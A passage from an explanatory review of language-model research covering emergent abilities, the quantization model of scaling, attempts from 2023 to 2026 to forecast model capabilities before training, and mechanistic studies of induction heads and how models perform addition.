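Schaeffer's argument starts from the smooth fall in loss. But a smooth total can be the sum of abrupt parts, as Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed. They suppose that predicting text depends on a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the frequency of the k-th quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after a model has learned n of them, the loss that remains above the minimum is roughly proportional to

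n^(−α)

which is a power law, like the ones that Kaplan and colleagues had measured. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same law in model size.

With α = 1, for example, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A model with the first 10 quanta lacks the one it needs in 5.8% of cases, a model with the first 20 in 3.0%, and a model with the first 40 in 1.5%. This share falls smoothly even though a model either has a given quantum or lacks it entirely.

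Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to say whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Some subtasks were much more common in the training data than others. The average loss followed a power law, while the network learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency.

Michaud and colleagues got less clear results on real language. They measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in a family of next-word models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size. For most, it improved at several sizes, which could mean that these tokens depend on many quanta, or that there are no discrete quanta and learning is gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also note that the sudden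 drops could be noise because they had only one run per size, a weakness that Zhao's team later examined.

Later work gives the theory partial support. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes real jumps in performance. The networks gradually build up useful internal features while still performing poorly, then suddenly master the whole task.

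In a study closer to ordinary pretraining, also described in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share it began to learn them, and model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so they did not depend on strict scoring. The smooth average loss that Schaeffer and colleagues rely on therefore does not guarantee that the loss on a particular kind of answer is smooth.

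### One general ability instead of many

Lu and colleagues questioned the list of abilities itself. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, they tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks, with and without solved examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge of Hindu mythology, which a model can memorise, and a test of grammar with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that most supposedly separate abilities are in-context learning, which larger models do better.

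This would help explain the long list of thresholds, because a single general skill could lie behind dozens of them. Size would still matter, since in-context learning itself improves as models grow. The explanation also does not cover every case, since GPT-3 solved 76.9% of two-digit additions with no examples in the prompt. According to the survey, the conclusion probably no longer applies to newer models, which do far better on maths and science questions. But these models have had extensive further training, so their scores cannot show what next-word prediction alone produced in the models that Lu and colleagues tested.

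### Sharp, unpredictable, or absent in small models

The claim that small models lack these abilities holds up best, but only if "small" is not defined by parameter count. Testing on extra arithmetic problems showed that small models already had some of the abilities they seemed to lack, and they gained others when developers trained them on more text. However, models trained on the same data may do no better than guessing until their loss is low enough, even on continuous measures, and some networks are too small to learn a task at all.

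Some changes remain sharp. Individual runs in Zhao's experiments either succeeded or failed, and GPT-3's two-digit addition improved too fast for the p^L formula to explain as gradual improvement. But the usual evidence for a sharp jump is an exact-match score from one run at each of a few sizes, which cannot distinguish a sudden change from a steep one or from luck. Emergence in the physicists' sense does not require an abrupt change. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that the term should require evidence of a new, simpler organisation inside the network, which a graph of scores cannot provide.

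Unpredictability is the weakest of the three claims as Wei and colleagues stated it. They were right that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending a line of scores near zero, but those scores contain almost no information, and the same models' probabilities for correct and incorrect answers contain more. Those probabilities might still not have been enough for a forecast in time, because Du and colleagues found the loss threshold of 2.2 only by training models past it, and the p^L formula helps only if someone knows how p will change. From 2023 on, researchers tried to forecast scores from measures that still change while exact match stays at zero.

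## 2023 to 2026: predicting an ability before the model is trained

Most forecasts of a model's abilities start from its loss, because loss follows a formula closely enough to extend to larger models. Developers usually train a series of small models, fit a curve of loss against training compute, and read off the loss that a planned large model should reach. They then use a second curve, which relates loss to the score on a task, to turn the predicted loss into a predicted score.

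### How a small error becomes a large one

Suppose a small model has a loss of 2.60 and the planned model will use 1,000 times as much compute. If the loss is proportional to compute^(−0.050), as Kaplan and colleagues found, the planned model should reach 2.60 × 1,000^(−0.050), or 1.84. If the true exponent is −0.055, it will reach 1.78 instead, so the forecast is off by about 3%.

The task is a four-option test. Models guess until their loss falls to 1.85, and then gain 2 percentage points for every further 0.01 nats:

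score = 25 + 200 × max(1.85 − loss, 0)

The predicted loss gives a score of 27%, barely better than guessing, but the model will score 39%. The developer also has to know where the curve bends. Every model with a loss above 1.85 scores 25%, so a developer with only such models cannot tell where the bend is, or whether there is one.

One outsider used the two-step method on GPT-4 before its release. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* reports that its author estimated the model's loss, then used that estimate to predict an MMLU score of 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The author was right that GPT-4 would beat the previous record of 75.2%, but predicted well under half of the gain.

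### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts by the company. One was of GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from that run. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

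The other forecast skipped the loss and went straight from compute to HumanEval, the set of 164 Python problems. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted

−(average of ln pass rate) = α C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. The logarithm makes early progress visible. A problem whose pass rate rises from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one that goes from 10% to 100%, while a plain average would hardly register the first change.

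The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula fails if a model never solves a problem. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

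A forecast across a thousandfold gap in compute is impressive, but it covered problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally. A new ability was most likely to appear on the 15 omitted problems. The thousandfold range may also be unusual. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested a similar formula on other models and one benchmark, and found its forecasts useful only when the small models were trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute.

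OpenAI also reported a task, Hindsight Neglect, where extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. The model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Locating the bend by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case, in which every available model still scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning models on a task moves the point where accuracy starts to rise to a higher loss, so weaker models begin to score above chance. Fine-tuning on more examples moved that point further.

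Suppose the bend is at a loss of 2.30 after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples, 2.20 after 1,000 and 2.10 after 250. Each fourfold cut in the number of examples lowers the loss at the bend by 0.10. If this trend continues down to five examples, as in a few-shot prompt, the bend for a model without fine-tuning would be at a loss of about 1.82. Snell and colleagues used a slightly more flexible curve, E(D) = k (log D)^α + C, where E is the loss at the bend, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants.

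They fitted the curve to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open family of next-word models, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The four tasks were MMLU, the GSM8K word problems, a common-sense test and a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true bend, and some were much closer.

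They then withheld the more capable of the small models to see how early the method would have worked. Its forecasts worked up to a factor of 4.3 ahead in compute for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense. These are short distances, and the standard for success was loose. Under Kaplan's law, lowering the loss from 1.9 to 1.8 takes nearly three times the compute, so the error in a forecast that only just passed could be about as large as the distance it covered.

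Snell and colleagues also predicted when larger LLaMA 2 models would begin to succeed on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's existing LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of them, with the 70-billion-parameter version solving 0.16%. The predicted threshold was about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this forecast because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

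The method also needs a few hundred solved examples of the task. It can estimate when a known skill will appear but cannot identify skills that nobody has thought to test.

### Why the wrong options matter

Multiple-choice scores pose a further problem because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.5. A larger model can therefore raise the right option's probability from 0.3 to 0.4 and still miss a question that the smaller model answered correctly.

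One study tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely the results on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That fell to 40% of the questions when the measure was the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score instead did not restore it.

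Averaging over many questions does not remove the problem, because shifts of probability between wrong options do not simply cancel out. A shift changes the score only if one of those options is a close rival to the right answer. Schaeffer's team suggested forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but did not show that this would work. For a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

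Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, reports an extreme example from two older model families, OPT and Pythia. As the models grew, their loss on MMLU mathematics questions fell by 31%, but their accuracy stayed at 19 to 20%, which is worse than guessing. The test had only 250 questions. Stronger models have since done far better on such subjects, so this was not a permanent limit.

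### How often the trend is regular

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues to see how often the second step, from loss to score, follows a simple trend. On 18 tasks, or 39%, the score was close to a straight-line function of a transformed loss. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

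Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another collection, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to improve sooner.

Lourie's team also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found clear differences in three. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend was visible over a wider range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular over a wider range, so 39% is not an estimate of what share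 of abilities is predictable in principle.

### When the training data stays the same

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (October 2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues were more optimistic about models that share training data. They built on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that such models have the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues tested two versions of the transformer that apply layer normalisation at different points. On a few tasks easy enough for small models, both fell on the same curve of score against loss.

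The relationship between loss and ability helps a developer choose between two designs. If one design reaches every loss with less compute, it also reaches the corresponding abilities with less compute, whatever they are. But the developer still does not know which abilities come with a loss that no model has reached, and the relationship does not hold if the training data changes.

The study also found a common source of error in the first step, predicting loss from compute. Small models are very sensitive to settings that developers have to choose, such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When the researchers tried 16 combinations at each model size, they could not estimate a scaling law reliably. With 64 the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate.

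Distant forecasts remained unreliable even with careful tuning. The researchers estimated the scaling law several times, each from a different set of 128 runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, mainly because the irreducible loss is hard to estimate before the curve starts to level off.

### Forecasting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the two-step method compounds the errors of both steps. They went straight from compute to score with

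−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. If Q is 0.40 and α is 0.2, for example, ten times the compute raises Q to 0.56.

The Apple team fitted this formula to runs of up to 6×10²¹ operations and used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 tests was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. The team left out runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing because the results were too noisy. Their method, like OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, therefore applies only once an ability has begun to show.

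Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replaced the formula with a small transformer trained on 9,504 curves of past models' scores. It predicts the scores for the rest of a training run from those in the first 20% and from the probabilities the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers gave the formula the true later losses. This method can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it cannot make a forecast before training starts.

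Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a measure that changes before a model can solve a task. They gave the model a worked solution from an expert or a stronger model and checked how well it predicted each token, for instance whether the correct token was among its top five predictions. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the crucial step when given the earlier ones. Across an 18-fold increase in compute, forecasts based on such measures had about half the error of forecasts based on loss or compute.

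### The 2021 forecasting contest

People have also forecast benchmark scores without fitting a curve to one developer's models. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at UC Berkeley ran a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, offering $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, a set of competition math problems that require a written answer. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved by June 30 of each of the next four years. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%.

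| Benchmark | Date | Forecast in 2021 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MATH | June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |

For 2024 the forecast on MATH was 31%, and Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024) put the actual score at 90%.

The first MATH result depended on lucky timing. It came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, which appeared on the day the forecasts came due. If they had come due a day earlier, the record would still have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. A scaling law for ordinary pretraining could not have predicted Minerva's result either, because its developers changed the training data.

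Some forecasters did better in the next round. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that the actual scores for June 2023 fell well within the ranges he and the platform Metaculus had given a year earlier, but Hypermind's updated forecast for MMLU was again far too low. Steinhardt noted that he had forgotten that larger models would also be trained on more data. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research.

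### What developers can and cannot predict

Developers can now predict the loss of a planned model well if they keep the training recipe fixed and tune their small models carefully. Gadre and colleagues found that average performance over dozens of tasks is also fairly predictable. Further progress on a task that existing models can partly do is fairly predictable too.

Developers still cannot reliably predict when a new skill will appear. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, notes that the kind of extrapolation that works for loss fails when abilities change suddenly. Its example of forecasting a new ability is still Snell's method, which can predict the abilities of models trained with up to about four times the compute.

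Abilities are hard to predict partly because chance affects whether and when a model learns them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten training runs at each of several model sizes, with only the random seed differing between runs of the same size. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs at each size learned the task, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but a forecast that is right about the average could still be wrong about the one run that a developer can afford.

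Signals inside the network may help predict when an ability will appear in an individual training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting when each run would develop induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The forecasts rely on an internal change that comes before these heads form, so they can be made only after training has started, and only for an ability whose mechanism researchers already understand.

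## 2022 to 2026: how models trained on text add numbers and learn from examples

A model can lower its loss on the sums in its training text by storing each answer or by learning a rule that produces many answers. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, but adding them column by column requires only the 100 sums of two single digits and a way of carrying. Training improves a stored answer only when the same sum appears again, but it can improve a rule with every sum in the text. The rule also lowers the loss on sums the text doesn't contain. Next-word prediction therefore favours a rule, provided the network can represent one and gradient descent can find it.

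This explains why a model might learn to add, but it doesn't show that any model has. To find out, researchers change numbers inside a trained network and see how its output changes. One of the first rules they found this way was for copying text, not for arithmetic.

### Induction heads

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the word "Mrs" comes up again. A good guess for the next token is "D", the first piece of "Dursley". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers make this guess together:

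1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The vector for "D" now includes the fact that "Mrs" came just before.
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, forms a query at the new "Mrs" that matches any position preceded by "Mrs". It finds "D" and raises the probability of "D" as the next token.

The same two steps work for any pair of tokens, even random ones that never occur together in the training text, so the heads are not using a stored list of common word pairs. The heads can also make predictions worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter", and a model gets worse at predicting "Potter" once it has induction heads.

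Olsson and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, followed 34 next-word models through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, which shows how much a model gains from the additional text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 as training went from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models cannot carry out an induction head's two steps in sequence, so they never developed the heads, and they gained little from longer texts.

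Two changes that happen together could have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also tested the link by changing the models. They altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which makes the first head unnecessary. One-layer models then learned from context too, and deeper models did so earlier in training. In small models without feed-forward layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. For their largest models, they had no such test and only 15 snapshots of each from training, so they call that evidence correlational.

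A drop in loss over a long text also differs from solving a task after a few examples. The evidence linking the two comes partly from individual attention heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One induction head matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. This head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same kind, which is similar to what a model must do with a few-shot prompt.

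Later experiments confirm that induction heads matter, but they don't show that these heads explain most few-shot learning. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports switching off every induction head in three models that had to predict artificial sequences. The performance of the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while that of the 3-billion-parameter model dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that hindering the formation of induction heads during training weakened in-context learning, and encouraging it had the opposite effect.

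However, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes few-shot performance on 19 tasks in ordinary language mainly to other heads, called function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. These heads hardly overlap with induction heads, although they also score fairly high on tests for induction. Feed-forward networks may contribute more to the mechanism than attention does. In a model with 70 million parameters, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that removing the top induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward network in the same layer lowered it by 2.16.

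### A small network that adds on a circle

The most complete account of a network doing arithmetic is of a tiny transformer that was not trained on ordinary text. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model to add numbers modulo 113. Numbers wrap around at 113 as hours do on a clock, so 70 + 80 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained the model on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

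The trained network turns each number into positions on circles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a has the angle wa. The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of that angle, and the later parts of the network combine them with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching formula gives the sine. Adding two numbers has become adding two angles. The score for each possible answer c is then roughly

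score(c) = Σ_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the correct answer, every angle in the sum is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. If each cosine had a weight of 1, the correct answer would score 5. An answer one too high would score about −2, because the five waves no longer peak together.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the calculation. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance. Keeping only those five in the output scores cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been noise. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

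They could also see how the network learned to do this. Over the first 1,400 passes through the training sums, it memorised them, answering those sums correctly but failing on others. It kept failing on the others until nearly 10,000 passes, then quickly became almost perfect, a delayed success that researchers call grokking. But the circles had been forming since about pass 1,400. While the network was still failing on new sums, the loss calculated from only the five frequencies was already falling, and its answers to the training sums depended more and more on those frequencies. Its accuracy on new sums jumped when it lost the memorised answers.

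The cause was probably weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of sums takes larger parameters than applying the rule does, so weight decay gradually favours the rule. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks memorised the sums but never learned the rule.

This network went through the same 3,800 or so sums up to 40,000 times in training, while a language model goes through most of its text a few times at most. When Nanda's team supplied enough different sums, performance on training sums and new sums improved together. A model trained on web text therefore need not memorise sums before learning the rule.

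Networks also don't all learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which changing the training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. Some apparent differences, though, come from the researchers' tools. Modular multiplication seemed to need a messier method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a transformer reduces it to addition. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1 modulo 7, as is 2 × 4 = 8.

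### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the same method in three models pretrained on general text. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

In all three, the vector for a number contains positions on four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. It also contains a part that grows steadily with the number. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix. To add 36 and 47, a model can add the angles on each circle:

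| Circle repeats every | Angle per unit | Angle for 36 | Angle for 47 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 144° | 216° | remainder 3 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 252° | 108° | last digit 3 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 169.2° | 298.8° | last two digits 83 |

In principle the last circle would be enough, but 82 and 83 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would give the wrong answer. They are 36° apart on the circle for last digits. The straight part is needed for larger sums, because 30 and 130 have the same position on all four circles.

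To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on one sum and saved the vector for its first number. Then they ran it on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's vector with the saved one, and measured how much the score of the first sum's answer rose. At the most effective layer, the full vector raised the score by 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. A vector rebuilt from the same number of directions, chosen to capture as much variation as possible, raised it by 6.13, and one rebuilt from a fit to powers of the number raised it by 3.09.

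Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced how GPT-J computes the sum across its 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position of the prompt. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the answer, and those from layer 19 on turn it into a token. With only 1% of its feed-forward neurons (the individual numbers computed inside those networks), GPT-J could still answer 80% of the sums it normally gets right.

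The researchers could not isolate the step that turns two helices into the helix for their sum. They suspect the models use the trigonometric identity that Nanda's team found in the small network, but other calculations could give the same result. The helix for the answer also explained less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. For three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix captured less of what GPT-J uses than the general-purpose baseline did.

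### Many overlapping rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had examined the same kind of model neuron by neuron and concluded that it has no single method for arithmetic. They studied all four basic operations in Llama 3 8B and found similar results in Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

The researchers began by replacing each component's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different problem to see which replacements changed the answer. A few attention heads and most of the feed-forward networks were important. When the researchers set everything else to its average activity, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the score it gave the right answer. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, did most of the computation for any one arithmetic operation.

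Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For the problem 226 − 68, one becomes active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or when the answer has a certain remainder. Each neuron has only a slight effect on its own. But suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165, and a third raises the scores of numbers ending in 8. Then only 158, the correct answer, has its score raised by all three. A program matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this sort.

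Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule applied to from about 95% to 66% on average, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall further because other rules still supported the right answer. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more, and far more than disabling the same number of unrelated neurons.

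Problems the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer, so the mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. In Pythia, the rules built up gradually from the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. The categories came from people looking for patterns they could recognise, so they could have missed an organised method that looks unfamiliar.

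### A pathway for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* describes addition in these models as more organised than a loose collection of rules. Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column, for example on whether the units digits are 7 and 1. They worked mainly with models that treat a three-digit number as a single token. Such a model has to produce an answer like 578 in one step, and its input doesn't force it to handle the digits separately.

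The test used pairs of problems, such as 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. The researchers ran the model on the first problem but set its units neurons to the activity they had on the second. If the units digit has its own pathway, the answer should become 573, with the first two digits of the first sum and the last digit of the second. The table shows how often the answer changed exactly as predicted.

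| Model | Units swapped | Tens swapped | Hundreds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These figures are for addition. A single swap often failed, especially in the largest model, so the pathways are either incomplete or not fully separate. They are also large, and in Llama 3 8B they together include about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in each relevant layer.

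None of these problems involved carrying. In a further test, the researchers replaced the units activity with activity from 347 + 415, where 7 and 5 make 12. The last digit tended to change to 2, but the tens digit mostly did not go up by one. Information about the carry must therefore come mainly from elsewhere in the network.

*Modular Arithmetic* also describes a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced addition in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found one pathway that estimates the rough size of the answer and another that computes its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway gives an estimate between 90 and 98 and the second gives a last digit of 5, so the answer must be 95.

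### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement is over description. A neuron that responds to even answers also responds to the circle of period 2, and one that responds to answers ending in 8 fits in the units pathway. Baeumel's team examined individual neurons and found, for instance, one for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds pathway and one for even answers in the units pathway. This was a small check by eye, but it suggests that some of Nikankin's rules of thumb are parts of the digit pathways. Claude has a similar split between size and last digit.

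The accounts disagree about whether the model has a general method for addition. Rotation on a helix works for any pair of numbers in its range, whereas a collection of rules may favour the right answer for only some pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that builds the answer's helix, and doing so would help to settle the disagreement. If the network uses trigonometric identities for this step, it has a general method. If it uses many separate neurons that each cover certain cases, then it stores numbers on a helix and adds them with Nikankin's rules. GPT-J's accuracy of 80.5% fits the second possibility better, although a general method with imprecise inputs would also make mistakes.

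Both figures can be right, because the studies also selected neurons differently. Nikankin's 1.5% are the neurons that most affect the answer, while Baeumel's 60% are those whose activity varies with the digits, whether or not they affect the answer much.

*Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the helix does not carry over to every model. It identifies directions inside a model that control its answer, meaning that swapping the values along them between two problems also swaps the answers. The directions most like circles produced 84% of this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Gemma 4 12B, a newer model that also accepts images.

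Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time. Juan and colleagues took pairs of answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and swapped only directions that don't influence the digit the model is about to write. The model still wrote 5, but in 77.6% of cases its second digit came from the other answer, so it had worked out both digits before writing either. In Gemma 2, an earlier model in the same family, Baeumel's team found a large pathway for the digit about to be written, a smaller one for the next digit and none for the digit after that. Both results fit a model that calculates about one digit ahead. But Juan's team used an instruction-trained version of Gemma, so their result is weaker evidence about what models learn from text prediction alone.

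*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of the missing part, the carry, based on how Alibaba's Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. In column addition, a carry is a whole number, but inside the model it looks more like a continuous quantity. For 123 + 392 + 136, the last two digits of the numbers add up to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. If they added up to 198, the quantity would be 1.98, and a slight overestimate would turn a carry of 1 into a carry of 2.

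This predicts that wrong digits will usually be off by one and will cluster where the quantity is close to a whole number, and Wen and colleagues found both. They could often read the correct digit from the model's internal state even when the model wrote the wrong one. They corrected a good share of the errors by comparing two signals in that state, the column sum and the carry. A similar rounding problem could also cause GPT-3's dropped carries, but that is a guess.

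### Accuracy follows the training text

If a model has a general method for sums, it should handle 23 about as well as 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this with GPT-J, whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in that text, then asked the model to add or multiply numbers below 100 and numbers from 1 to 50. They also had it convert units of time. The last column of the table gives the difference in accuracy between the most common tenth of the numbers and the least common tenth. (For conversions, the counts are of the number and the unit occurring close together.)

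| Task, with 16 solved examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Common minus rare, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4% | 82.7 |
| Decades to years | 100% | 0 |

In multiplication, accuracy for 24 was more than 20 points higher than for 23. Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times. The only task without a gap between common and rare numbers was converting decades to years, which only requires writing a zero at the end. More examples in the prompt usually raised accuracy, but they often widened the gap too, because much of the improvement was on common numbers.

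Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the differences. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easier to multiply, and the study did not separate frequency from difficulty. But they argue that searching for exact copies of a sum, as the GPT-3 paper did, cannot establish whether a model is reasoning, because accuracy correlates even with how often a single number appears in the text.

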